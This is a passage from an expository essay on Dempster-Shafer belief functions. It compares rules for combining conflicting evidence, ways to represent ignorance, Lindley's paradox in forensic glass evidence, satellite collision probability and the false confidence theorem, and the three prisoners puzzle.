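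Somebody also has to choose the discount. In Zadeh's case the choice hardly matters between 1 and 10 per cent, but for Dora and Ed it would. Xu and colleagues also object that Shafer's discounting departs from probability, because a doctor's probability distribution stops being one once a share of it moves to the whole frame. Their evidential reasoning rule keeps doubt about a source separate from ignorance in the evidence. With 10 per cent doubt, it gives meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and a tumour 0.01, with nothing uncommitted. The practical difference is small here, but Shafer's version gives a 0.05 chance that both doctors are unreliable, which might be useful to somebody deciding whether to call in a third.

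### Leaving the conflict where it falls

Philippe Smets left out the rescaling. In his transferable belief model, which keeps belief separate from the probabilities people use for betting, the conflict stays as mass on the empty set. For the two doctors, the empty set gets 0.9999 and a tumour gets 0.0001. The large number is a sign that a doctor is wrong or that the patient has an illness missing from the list, such as an infection neither doctor considered. Rescaling would hide that sign. In *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (2010), Pichon and Denœux justify Smets's version by the principle that nobody should commit more belief than the evidence requires.

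But the mass on the empty set doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can't go down, because the empty set's intersection with any later evidence is still empty. Over a long series of mostly reliable reports with occasional mistakes, nearly all the mass can end up on the empty set even when the list of possibilities is complete. Rescaling at the end removes that mass and gives the same result as using Dempster's rule at every step. Smets's version is therefore most useful for monitoring conflict.

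Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflict to the whole frame, which treats a contradiction as a reason for ignorance. A tumour then gets 0.0001 and the other 0.9999 is uncommitted. Yager's rule has a recent use in machine learning, where programmers train a neural network by calculating how much a small change in each quantity would affect its output. Dempster's rule divides by 1 − K, so these effects grow without limit as the conflict approaches 1. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) points out that programmers then have to stop 1 − K from getting too small, a fix that has no meaning in terms of belief. With Yager's rule, the corresponding measure of sensitivity is 1.00 at every level of conflict. This is a good computational reason to use the rule in a network, but it isn't evidence that the rule combines evidence correctly.

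Yager's rule, unlike Dempster's, has the drawback that its results depend on the order of combination. Suppose three independent witnesses each have a reliability of 0.9, and two say that the light was red while one says it wasn't. If we combine two who disagree first, their conflict is assigned to ignorance, and the remaining witness then raises belief that the light was red to 0.83. If we combine the two who agree first, that belief reaches 0.99, but the third witness lowers it to 0.10. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in either order. We can remove the dependence on order by combining all three reports in one step and assigning the conflict to ignorance only at the end, but this gives 0.10, which is strange when two of three equally reliable witnesses said the light was red.

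### Should anyone combine conflicting evidence at all?

Zadeh himself proposed restricting Dempster's rule. His *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) treats the theory as a way of retrieving information from database tables. Zadeh and Anca Ralescu's *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) represents each source as a column in a single table, where each entry is a set of possible values. Two sources can be combined only if they could be columns of a table in which the two entries in every row share at least one possible value.

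The doctors fail this test. One column would have to contain "meningitis" in 99 per cent of the rows and the other "concussion" in 99 per cent, so most rows would contain both. Dora and Ed also fail it when they disagree, because 80 per cent of the rows would contain "red" and 50 per cent "not red", so at least 30 per cent would contain both. The test seems too strict, because courts often hear witnesses like these and it is reasonable to believe the more reliable one. The condition does suit sources that describe proportions in one population, where a contradiction means that somebody has miscounted.

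*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule altogether for similar reasons. In its example, two sources describe a coin's bias, and the rule gives a much larger bias than either source reported. If both report that heads has a probability of 0.6, for instance, the rule gives 0.69. Combining these reports with the rule is the same mistake as combining the two clerks' counts of the boxes of lamps, so the example doesn't affect the rule's use for independent clues to a single fact.

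Dezert, Tchamova and Han challenged Dempster's rule with an electrical circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They connected three lamps, one for each diagnosis, to a battery through two branches, one for each doctor, and used 0.9 and 0.1 in place of Zadeh's 0.99 and 0.01. With one branch switched on, the meningitis lamp received about 32.5 milliamps, the tumour lamp 3.6 and the concussion lamp none. The other branch swapped the figures for meningitis and concussion. With both branches on, the meningitis and concussion lamps received 32.5 milliamps each and the tumour lamp 6.9. These currents are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the total, which are the averages of the doctors' figures, whereas Dempster's rule assigns a value of 1 to a tumour. Dezert and his colleagues concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule.

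The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Currents from two branches add up, so their shares come out as an average, but this is no reason to think that the doctors' opinions about one patient with one illness should combine in the same way. Averaging also fails in simple cases. If two independent witnesses each support a claim to degree 0.9, the average is still 0.9, so the second witness adds no support.

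Dezert and colleagues favour a rule called PCR6, which divides each piece of conflict between the sets that caused it, in proportion to their masses. In the doctors example, it gives meningitis and concussion 0.486 each and a tumour 0.028. This looks sensible, and unlike discounting it doesn't need anyone to judge how reliable the doctors are. But it divides the conflict in the same way whether a doctor was mistaken, the list of illnesses was incomplete or one doctor examined the wrong patient.

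They also give an example that doesn't depend on strong conflict. One doctor puts some mass on illness A and the rest on {A, B}. The other divides their mass among {A, B}, a third illness C and the whole frame. Dempster's rule then returns exactly the first doctor's masses, however much the second puts on C. Suppose the first doctor has 0.7 on A and 0.3 on {A, B}, and the second has 0.2 on {A, B}, 0.7 on C and 0.1 on the whole frame. The conflict is 0.7, but the combined masses are still 0.7 on A and 0.3 on {A, B}.

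Xu and colleagues answer that the second doctor adds nothing because the first has ruled out C completely and the second has no view on whether it is A or B. As with Zadeh's doctors, the problem is that the rule treats a zero as certainty that a diagnosis is wrong. If we discount the first doctor's evidence by 10 per cent, C gets a degree of belief of 0.19 and A falls from 0.7 to 0.51.

Xu and colleagues have a stronger reply to another of Dezert's arguments, that Dempster's rule disagrees with Bayes' theorem whenever the prior isn't uniform. In the example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2. Three independent observations, taken separately, would change it to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Bayes' theorem gives 0.73 for all three together, while combining the three posteriors by Dempster's rule gives 0.14. But each posterior already contains the prior, so the second calculation counts it three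 times. If we enter the prior once and represent each observation by its normalised likelihoods, Dempster's rule also gives 0.73.

Zadeh's example is still the standard test for new methods. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) starts its numerical examples with an extreme conflict of the same kind and calls the result of Dempster's rule unbelievable. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) uses possibility theory to assess each illness separately for each doctor, so the possibility of a tumour stays at 0.01. This avoids the odd result by leaving the two opinions uncombined, and somebody still has to combine them. Passing this test is also weak evidence for a new rule. The answer people expect depends on their suspicion that a doctor has made a mistake, and Dempster's rule gives that answer after a one per cent discount.

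## Representing ignorance, with and without a prior

Combining evidence has to start somewhere. Bayes' theorem starts from a prior probability, which a person needs even if they have no evidence yet. Dempster's rule can start from the vacuous belief function, which changes nothing when we combine it with another mass function. Shafer's case for representing ignorance in this way has three premises:

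1. Having no evidence about a question is different from having evenly balanced evidence.
2. A single additive number for a claim cannot show the difference.
3. If people with no evidence divide their belief evenly, their answers change when they list the same possibilities differently.

In *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, Didier Dubois compares a die that people have thrown many times and found fair with one that nobody has ever thrown. Someone who divides belief evenly among the faces gives a six a probability of 1/6 with either die, although they know far more about the tested one. With belief functions, each face of the tested die gets mass 1/6, while all the mass for the untested die stays on the whole frame. A six then has a degree of belief of 1/6 for the tested die, and a degree of belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for the untested die.

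A probability of 1/2 can represent ignorance about a claim and its opposite, but this fails with three possibilities. They form six claims that are neither certain nor impossible, three about single possibilities and three about pairs. An ignorant person has no reason to rank any of these above another, but a pair's probability must be the sum of its members' probabilities, so the six claims cannot all have probability 1/2.

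### Life near Sirius

Shafer's book illustrates the effect of relisting the possibilities with an example that Cuzzolin retells. Some scientists have no evidence about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If they list two possibilities, life and no life, an even split gives life a probability of 1/2. Then they notice that Sirius may have no planets. The list becomes life, planets without life, and no planets, and an even split now gives life a probability of only 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius.

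Dubois considers a similar question but divides the possibility of life in two. If animal life, only plant life and no life are treated as equally probable, the probability of life rises to 2/3.

| List of possibilities | Probability of life, even split | Degree of belief in life | Plausibility of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life; no life | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Life; planets without life; no planets | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
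| Animal life; only plant life; no life | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The vacuous belief function gives the same answer on every list, because refining a frame leaves mass on the whole frame where it is.

Quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to cover a mile. If we spread probability evenly over the times, the probability that it took less than a minute and a half is 1/2. But its speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and a minute and a half corresponds to 40. If we instead spread probability evenly over the speeds, the same claim, now stated as the car going faster than 40, has a probability of 2/3.

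### Bayesian replies and what they cost

Bayesians don't have to divide belief evenly. In *Two probabilities*, an online discussion, one commenter writes that a person who gives 1/k to each of k options "is NOT a Bayesian". An astronomer might judge that Sirius has planets with probability 0.5 and that, if it does, one of them has life with probability 0.01. Life then gets 0.005 on either of Shafer's lists. The Sirius example is therefore a good argument against even division, which Keynes called the principle of indifference, but it doesn't show that additive probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. However, the astronomer has to supply two numbers with little evidence for them, and the resulting 0.005 looks the same as a figure from a survey of a thousand similar stars.

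A Bayesian can show how firm a probability is by saying how much new evidence would change it. Suppose both dice land on six three times in a row. The probability of another six with the tested die stays close to 1/6. For the untested die, a Bayesian who began with an even spread over all possible sets of chances for the six faces now gives another six a probability of 4/9. So a full probability model distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, even though the initial 1/6 doesn't. But the model needs a prior over the chances, and an even spread raises the car problem again because it is uneven on other scales.

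In 1946 the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys offered a way around this, a rule that derives a prior from the statistical model of the experiment and gives matching answers whichever scale we use for the unknown quantity. If we plan to toss a coin of unknown bias once and it lands heads, Jeffreys's prior gives a probability of 3/4 that the next toss will land heads, while an even spread gives 2/3. However, the prior depends on the design of the experiment. If the plan was to keep tossing until the first head, Jeffreys's rule gives 2/3 for the same result. In *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a review of a theory without priors, the statistician Ryan Martin notes that there is still no agreement on which default priors are right, if any are. For a short list such as the one for Sirius, symmetry only leads back to the even split.

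Someone who can't choose a single prior can also use a set of them. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* that a set of probabilities represents ignorance properly, by giving an interval from 0 to 1, and said he could not fully understand why Shafer rejected this reading of his theory. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) explains that no single probability function can represent a complete lack of belief, but the set of all probability functions can, and so can the vacuous belief function.

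These two representations differ as soon as there is evidence. After the positive medical test with a likelihood ratio of 9, a set containing every prior between 0 and 1 still gives some posteriors close to 0 and others close to 1, so the interval is unchanged, and no amount of inconclusive evidence will change it. If we admit only priors between 0.1 and 0.9, the posteriors run from 0.5 to 0.99, but we then have to justify those limits. Shafer's method starts from the vacuous belief function and reaches a degree of belief of 0.89 from the test alone.

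That ease has a drawback too. A message headed *Re: Total Ignorance*, from an email discussion among researchers, calls belief functions a "dangerous 'easy way out'" of hard modelling problems. Its writer had stopped using them to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones because they replace a visible prior with hidden assumptions that most modellers don't fully understand. The example of Fred's report of ice relied on such an assumption about what he says when he is careless.

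Ignorance about individuals matters in court. Suppose a criminal on an island has a trait that one person in a hundred shares, and the police find a suspect with it. If there are 100 other inhabitants and everyone is equally likely to be guilty before the trait is considered, the probability that the suspect is guilty is 1/2. With 1,000 others, it is 0.09. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) uses belief functions to express complete ignorance about individuals in problems like this, without Dempster's rule. But according to the paper, choosing the relevant population is still a problem.

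### A diffuse prior that acts as strong evidence

In statistics, the possibilities are often the values of an unknown quantity, called a parameter. Bayesians often express ignorance about a parameter with a diffuse prior, which spreads probability thinly over a wide range. This can have an odd effect when one value is of special interest.

In *Lindley's Paradox* (1982), Shafer considers a forensic case in which a burglar has broken a window and the police find a glass fragment on a suspect's clothing. They know the window's refractive index, a measure of how strongly glass bends light, to be 1.518458. The fragment measures 1.518472 with a standard error of 0.0000219. The reading is 0.64 standard errors from the window's value, so a standard significance test gives no reason to doubt a match.

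A Bayesian compares the probability density of the reading under the two explanations. If the indices match, the density is 14,850. If the fragment came from elsewhere, the density has to be estimated from data on glass in general. In a British survey of 939 specimens of broken window glass, about 3 per cent had an index between 1.518 and 1.519, which gives a density of 0.03 / 0.001 = 30. The likelihood ratio in favour of a match is therefore about 500.

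The two methods agree so far, but they would disagree if the reading had been three standard errors from the window's value. If the indices match, an error at least that large has a probability of only 0.003, so a significance test would firmly reject a match. The density under a match would drop to about 200, but this is still nearly seven times 30, so the likelihood ratio would favour a match. This disagreement is called Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, although Jeffreys had studied it earlier.

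This happens because a diffuse prior makes every small range of values improbable, including the range around the reading. If we spread the prior ten times as widely, its density falls to 3 and the ratio in favour of a match becomes ten times larger. A person who knows less about glass would spread the prior more widely, so their ignorance would count as stronger evidence against the suspect.

If the spread describes known frequencies, the Bayesian argument is much more reasonable, because a chance near-match is then rare. Lindley accepted the odds in such cases, though he advised checking the assumptions whenever the data are unusual under both hypotheses. Shafer doubted that anyone had suitable frequencies. Only about 28 of the surveyed specimens fell between 1.518 and 1.519, too few to show whether the indices are evenly spread at the fifth decimal place. Manufacturers now control the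 index so closely that large quantities of glass may be indistinguishable.

The survey also covered windows, but the fragment might have come from any kind of glass. More than 10 per cent of the 551 fragments found in 100 men's suits at a dry cleaner's were in the same range, which would reduce the ratio from 500 to under 150. One suit contained 166 of the fragments.

Shafer represents the reading by a nested belief function, with focal sets that are intervals around it. He represents the survey by a belief function that says the index is either the window's value or a random draw from the survey. If he takes the survey at face value, Dempster's rule has the same trouble as Bayes' theorem. The wider the spread, the closer the degree of belief in a match gets to 1, however far the reading is from the window's value. He therefore discounts the survey by some share a. For a very wide spread,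 the degree of belief in a match is then

(1 − a)p / [a + (1 − a)p],

where p is the probability of an error at least as large as the one observed, if the indices match.

| Distance in standard errors | p | Likelihood ratio for a match | Degree of belief, 1% discount | Degree of belief, 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.52 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 6.7 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

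The discount solves the problem at three standard errors, but at two the answer depends heavily on the size of the discount. The forensic scientist Ian Evett had proposed a simpler procedure, which ignores the evidence if a significance test rejects a match and otherwise stresses how rare a chance near-match would be. Shafer calculates that this procedure guarantees a degree of belief above 0.999 only if the discount is at most about 1 in 10,000.

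He also shows how to express vague knowledge about glass without a diffuse prior. Suppose someone believes only that indices are spread widely between 1.51 and 1.53. An even density gives any interval of width 0.00001 a probability of 0.0005. Shafer instead divides most of the mass among 664 intervals of five different widths and leaves 0.07 on the whole range. An interval of width 0.00001 then has a plausibility of 0.077, because the distribution might have a lump there. If the indices match, the reading has a probability of about 0.15 of falling in such an interval, so the evidence may favour a match by as little as 2 to 1.

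A Bayesian could also allow for lumps, but Shafer points out that averaging over all their possible positions gives a flat density again. A Bayesian expert could still report the ratio for each survey, 500 and 150, both of which favour a match here. Lindley's paradox is a reason to distrust wide priors as a neutral starting point when one value is singled out, but it is a much weaker objection to priors based on relevant data.

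### Belief functions for a parameter

Shafer's book avoids a prior by turning likelihoods directly into a nested belief function. The plausibility of each parameter value is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value:

pl(θ) = L(θ) / max L.

As in any nested belief function, a set is as plausible as its most plausible member. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) gives Denœux's justification for this formula. The belief function should depend only on the likelihoods and should give the Bayesian posterior when combined with a prior, and the formula gives the least committed belief function that does both.

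Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. The most likely chance of heads is 0.7, and a chance of 0.5 has a plausibility of 0.44. No lower chance is more plausible, so the degree of belief that the coin favours heads is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56.

Dempster's own method keeps more of Fisher's fiducial argument. Dempster imagined that each toss draws a random threshold between 0 and 1, and that the coin lands heads if the threshold is no higher than its chance of heads. If 7 of 10 tosses land heads, the chance must lie between the seventh and eighth lowest thresholds. We don't know the thresholds, but we know their distribution, so we can calculate the probability that the whole interval lies above 0.5.

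| Method | Support for "the coin favours heads" | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, even prior | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Dempster's thresholds | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood-based belief function | 0.56 | 1 |

Dempster's interval is much narrower than the likelihood-based one, and the statistician John Aitchison showed in 1968 why this is suspicious. Dempster's method can make two hypotheses less uncertain after an observation that is equally probable under both. Suppose someone draws one of ten tickets. Under hypothesis A, tickets 1 to 5 produce a red light, and under hypothesis B, tickets 4 to 8 do. If the light turns red, tickets 1 to 3 point to A, tickets 6 to 8 point to B, and tickets 4 and 5 fit both. After we discard tickets 9 and 10, A and B each have a degree of belief of 3/8 and a plausibility of 5/8. But red had a probability of 1/2 under either hypothesis, so it should not be evidence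 for either one.

Lindley raised Aitchison's objection with Shafer in 1973, and Shafer conceded it. He turned to the likelihood-based method, which leaves all the mass on {A, B} in this case, but later gave that up too because its answers depend on the order of the steps. In 1982 he argued that the same statistical model is compatible with many belief functions, and that the choice should depend on the evidence for the model. If the model comes from a known distribution of measurement errors, for instance, he would use the fiducial argument. He has also asked how anyone could know that an unknown member of a certain family of distributions governs an observation, a question that applies equally to Bayesians who use such models.

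### Satellites and false confidence

To decide whether a predicted close approach is dangerous enough to justify moving a satellite, operators usually calculate a probability of collision from tracking data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a problem with this number called probability dilution. Once the uncertainty about the satellites' positions passes a certain point, worse data make the calculated probability smaller.

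Suppose the best estimate is that two satellites will collide head-on. If the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, equals their combined radius, the probability of collision is 0.39. At ten times the combined radius it is 0.005, and at a hundred times it is 0.00005. As the uncertainty grows, the probability spreads over a larger area, while the area that counts as a collision stays the same size. By additivity, the rest of the probability goes to "no collision". With an uncertainty of ten times the combined radius, an analyst will always be at least 99.5 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that such large uncertainties are typical.

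Operators can respond to much smaller probabilities. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this rule catches about 91 per cent of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, 65 per cent when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times. If the combined radius is five metres, the rule can't flag a collision until the uncertainty falls below about 170 metres.

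Balch and colleagues prove the false confidence theorem. Whatever the true value of a continuous parameter, some false claim about it will receive a probability of at least 0.99 in at least 95 per cent of repetitions of the experiment. The same holds for other high probabilities and frequencies. The theorem applies to ordinary Bayesian posteriors with any prior, and to fiducial distributions.

The proof takes a tiny interval around the true value and considers the claim that the value lies outside it. Suppose an instrument measures a length with a standard error of 1 millimetre, and we use a flat prior. The claim that the length lies more than 0.001 millimetres from its true value is false. Yet no interval 0.002 millimetres wide has a posterior probability as high as 0.001, so the false claim has a posterior probability above 0.999 after every reading.

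Critics can object that nobody would make this claim, because they would need to know the true value to state it. Martin replies that false confidence also affects ordinary-looking claims, and that how reliably we judge a set should not depend on its size. The satellite example gives him some support, since "no collision" is a claim of this form and operators have a practical reason to ask about it.

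The better Bayesian defence is that the probability of collision is meant to be correct on average across many encounters. As *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes, the standard calculation is a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. If that prior roughly matches how satellites actually pass each other, about 5 in 1,000 encounters with a calculated probability of 0.005 will end in a collision. Poor data can't identify which encounters those will be, so a low probability is correct on average. Balch and colleagues allow in a footnote that a posterior from a prior based on real frequencies might count as a frequency. The low probability becomes dangerous if an operator takes it as a reason to stop tracking, or uses the same threshold regardless of data quality.

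Balch and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for satellites actually on a collision course, however rare they are. They recommend moving a satellite whenever the uncertainty regions around the two objects overlap, which limits the risk of missing a collision to a level the operator chooses. This can lead to many unnecessary manoeuvres. If the objects have a combined radius of 5 metres and the uncertainty is 500 metres, a 95 per cent region extends about 1.2 kilometres from the estimated position. If the flat prior is right, fewer than 1 in 20,000 of the resulting manoeuvres would prevent a collision.

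### Inferential models

Martin and the statistician Chuanhai Liu have developed a general method with the same kind of guarantee, which they call an inferential model. They require it to be valid, meaning that it gives each false claim a degree of belief of 0.95 or more in at most 5 per cent of repetitions, with the corresponding limit at every other level. The false confidence theorem implies that no additive method of the usual kind can meet this requirement for every claim.

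For the satellites, we can give each possible position a plausibility equal to the probability of an error at least as large as that position implies. The plausibility of a collision is then the plausibility of the most plausible position in which the satellites collide. The table compares this plausibility with the flat-prior probability of a collision when the estimated miss distance is five times the combined radius.

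| Uncertainty ÷ combined radius | Probability of collision | Plausibility of collision | Degree of belief in no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.015 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

As the data get worse, the probability of collision rises and then falls, while its plausibility keeps rising towards 1. The degree of belief in a collision is 0 in every row, so poor data lead to ignorance instead of confidence in either direction. But an operator can learn little from the last two rows about which of many poorly tracked satellites to move first.

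Validity is easy to achieve, because the vacuous belief function supports only the whole frame and so never supports a false claim. Much recent work therefore studies how informative a valid method can be. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) explains that the parameter values with a plausibility above 0.05 form a 95 per cent confidence region, so a more efficient model gives a smaller region. Martin's review reports that, with large samples, inferential models are as efficient as the classical methods. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) covers combining several such results, and *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) applies the approach to predictions from past cases.

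Martin's basic method assumes that nobody has any prior information, which he admits is rarely realistic. An operator usually knows something about how often satellites come close without colliding, and the basic method ignores this information, which a Bayesian would use. Martin has also worked on versions that accept partial prior information, which would let an operator enter a rough limit on the collision rate without inventing the rest of a prior.

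## Changing one's mind on new information: conditioning and the three prisoners

Anyone who measures evidential support with numbers needs a rule for changing them when they learn something. Bayesians use conditioning, which determines the new probabilities. Bayes' theorem, which nobody disputes, only relates the probabilities within one distribution. In *Rejoinder* (2021), the statisticians Gong and Meng accept Shafer's criticism that statisticians, themselves included, have blurred the distinction between conditioning and the theorem.

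Shafer bases the justification for the rule on games of chance, where the order of play fixes what a player can learn and when. Suppose someone throws a fair die out of our sight and always tells us whether the number is even or odd. If we hear "even", conditioning raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. This is right because, over many throws, a third of the "even" reports will follow a six. If the person instead says "even" only for a six and "below six" for every other number, "even" is still true when we hear it, but the probability of a six is now 1.

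A protocol specifies in advance what we might be told and under which conditions. Conditioning on E is strictly justified if the protocol gives a list of possible lessons, exactly one of which is true, and we learn the true one. "Even" and "odd" form such a list, but "even" and "below six" don't, because a two is both. The reporter can then choose which to tell us, and we can't interpret the report without knowing how they choose.

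### The three prisoners

Art, Bob and Carl are in prison. One will die in the morning and the other two will go free. Art gives each man a 1/3 probability of dying. The guard knows who will die but may not tell Art anything about his own fate. Art argues that at least one of the other two will go free, so the guard would give nothing away by naming one who will. The guard agrees and says that Carl will go free.

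If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", he rules out Carl and rescales, so he and Bob each have a 1/2 probability of dying. If the guard had named Bob, Art would also have reached 1/2 for himself. So his probability of dying seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard says, just because he asked.

The mistake is like the one with the die. If Art is going to die, "Bob will go free" and "Carl will go free" are both true, and the guard chooses between them. Art should therefore condition on "the guard names Carl". If Bob is going to die, the guard has to name Carl, and if Carl is going to die, he has to name Bob. Let x be the probability that he names Carl if Art is going to die. Then

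P(Art dies | guard names Carl) = (x/3) / (x/3 + 1/3) = x / (1 + x).

| If Art is going to die, the guard names | Art's probability of dying after "Carl" | After "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Always Carl | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either, with equal chance | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always Bob | 0 | 1/2 |

If the guard tosses a fair coin when he has a choice, Art's probability stays at 1/3, as Art had told the guard it would. Bob's rises to 2/3 because the guard could have named Bob and didn't.

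The figure of 1/2 would be correct if Art had asked "Will Carl go free?" and the guard had said yes. The guard could then have answered only "yes" or "no", and "no" would have meant that Art was safe.

Pearl illustrates the role of the guard's choice by imagining a thousand guards who don't know about one another and who all name the same man. If each would toss a fair coin when he had a choice, every guard who names Carl doubles the odds that Bob rather than Art will die. After ten guards, Art's probability of dying is 1/1025. But someone who conditions on "Carl will go free" keeps Art's probability at 1/2, because the later guards only repeat what the first one said.

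### When nobody knows how the guard chooses

Art may have no idea how the guard chooses. Shafer accepts that he then has no way to make a good Bayesian argument. It looks like a case for belief functions, but in a 1978 review of Shafer's book, the statistician Persi Diaconis used the puzzle as an objection to them. To apply the theory, we need a frame that includes the guard's answer:

| Focal set | Mass |
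|---|---|
| Art dies, and the guard names Bob or Carl | 1/3 |
| Bob dies, and the guard names Carl | 1/3 |
| Carl dies, and the guard names Bob | 1/3 |

When the guard names Carl, Dempster's rule narrows Art's focal set to "Art dies, and the guard names Carl" but keeps its full mass of 1/3. Bob's mass also stays, and the rule discards Carl's because it contradicts the guard's answer. After rescaling, Art and Bob have 1/2 each. Art also has 1/2 if the guard names Bob. Either way, the degree of belief and the plausibility that Art dies are both 1/2, so the result no longer shows that anything about the guard was unknown.

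The alternative, as with the burglar in the rooming house, is to condition every probability distribution that fits the masses. Here that means letting x run from 0 to 1, so Art's probability of dying lies between 0 and 1/2. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, propose this as the definition of conditional belief and give a formula that avoids going through the distributions one by one:

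Bel(A|B) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(not A and B)]

Pl(A|B) = Pl(A and B) / [Pl(A and B) + Bel(not A and B)].

"Art dies and the guard names Carl" has a degree of belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/3. "Somebody else dies and the guard names Carl" has a degree of belief and a plausibility of 1/3. Given that the guard names Carl, the formulas therefore give a degree of belief of 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0 that Art dies, and a plausibility of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Fagin and Halpern also proved that conditioning a belief function in this way always produces another belief function.

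They also explain where the single figure of 1/2 comes from. Dempster's rule gives the answer that would be right if the guard named Carl whenever he could (x = 1). This is like the rule's assumption about a careless Fred, but with the prisoners it leads to a contradiction. For the rule's answer to be right both after "Carl" and after "Bob", the same guard would have to always name Carl and always name Bob when he has a choice.

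Some researchers nonetheless accepted 1/2. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade argued that it is reasonable because Art started with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. Pearl replies that the two are no longer equally likely, because the guard could have named Bob but not Art. This seems right whenever the guard has some chance of naming either of the other two prisoners, and the example of the thousand guards makes it hard to reject.

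### Pearl's sandwich principle

Pearl extends the objection beyond this puzzle with a "sandwich principle," which says that the degree of belief in a claim should lie between the values it would have if we learned B and if we learned not B. If both values are 1/2, the degree of belief should already be 1/2. Dempster's rule violates this principle, because Art's degree of belief that he will die is 1/3 before he hears an answer and 1/2 after either answer. Conditioning every distribution also violates it, because the lower probability is 1/3 beforehand and 0 after either answer.

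In another of Pearl's examples, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul's probability of winning is 1/2, whatever the filling. But his degree of belief that he will win is 0, because neither side of the coin proves that Peter guesses correctly. If Mary tells Paul that the filling is ham, one side of the coin does prove that Peter is correct, and Paul's degree of belief rises to 1/2. The same would happen if she said turkey. No masses conflict here, so the rescaling in Dempster's rule isn't the cause. Pearl traces the problem to measuring belief by the probability of a proof. He warns that people who acted on such numbers would spend money on useless information.

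Nic Wilson replied that lower probabilities also break the principle, as they do for Art, so it can't be a general rule of plausible reasoning. Pearl grants that lower probabilities break it, but he regards them as a record of missing knowledge and not as a guide to action. He also points out that they obey a weaker version, in which the probability before learning always lies between the lowest and highest values possible afterwards. For Art, 1/3 lies between 0 and 1/2. One can therefore always pick a value from each interval so that the sandwich principle holds. Dempster's rule gives the single value 1/2 after either answer, so no such choice is possible for Art's initial 1/3.

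Shafer agrees with Wilson and Smets that the principle is unconvincing in general. It is stated in terms of conditioning, which he thinks has no meaning outside probability, and it appeals to us only when we know that we will learn either B or not B. He says that nobody should apply Dempster's rule to the three prisoners. The rule requires that no bias affect how two items of evidence interact, but the guard always picks an answer that leaves Art among the possible victims. Bayesian conditioning on "Carl will go free" fails for the same reason.

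However, Shafer adds that the rule might be appropriate if the figures of 1/3 came from items of evidence that happened to balance rather than from a random choice of victim. Pearl asks whether three incriminating clues, one against each prisoner, would then make the rule legitimate. If so, Art's degree of belief would again rise to 1/2 whatever the guard said. Pearl's objection is stronger, because the source of the 1/3 has no effect on the guard's bias.

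Smets, by contrast, defended the results. In his example, three people are potential killers, and each draws a weapon at random, a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8. Somebody picks one of the three to be the killer, and we don't know how. The degree of belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three draw one. The degree rises to 0.2 once we learn who the killer is, whichever of the three it is. Smets argues that 0.008 is sensible, since the person who picks the killer might prefer knives and might look at the weapons before choosing.

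Pearl then considers a case where we know for certain that the killer is chosen before the weapons. The probability of a gun is then 0.2, however the killer was chosen, and he doubts that belief functions can express the knowledge that makes this true. The order of events also settles the sandwich example. If Mary could choose the filling after seeing Peter's coin, she could make sure he was wrong, and 0 would be a reasonable figure for Paul's assurance of winning. But she made the sandwich first, and Paul knows it. A Bayesian uses this knowledge, which the masses alone leave out, by treating the coin as independent of the filling.

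### Dilation and the price of each rule

Art began with a probability of exactly 1/3, but conditioning every distribution gives him an interval from 0 to 1/2. Statisticians call this dilation, meaning the new interval contains the old one and is wider, whatever a person learns.

Some cases of dilation are easy to understand, even though the idea sounds absurd. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe a trial in which two patients, Oreta and Tang, receive different treatments, and a fair draw decides who gets which. Before the draw, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2 by symmetry, whichever treatment is better. Once we know who got which treatment, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because it now depends on which treatment is better, and we don't know that.

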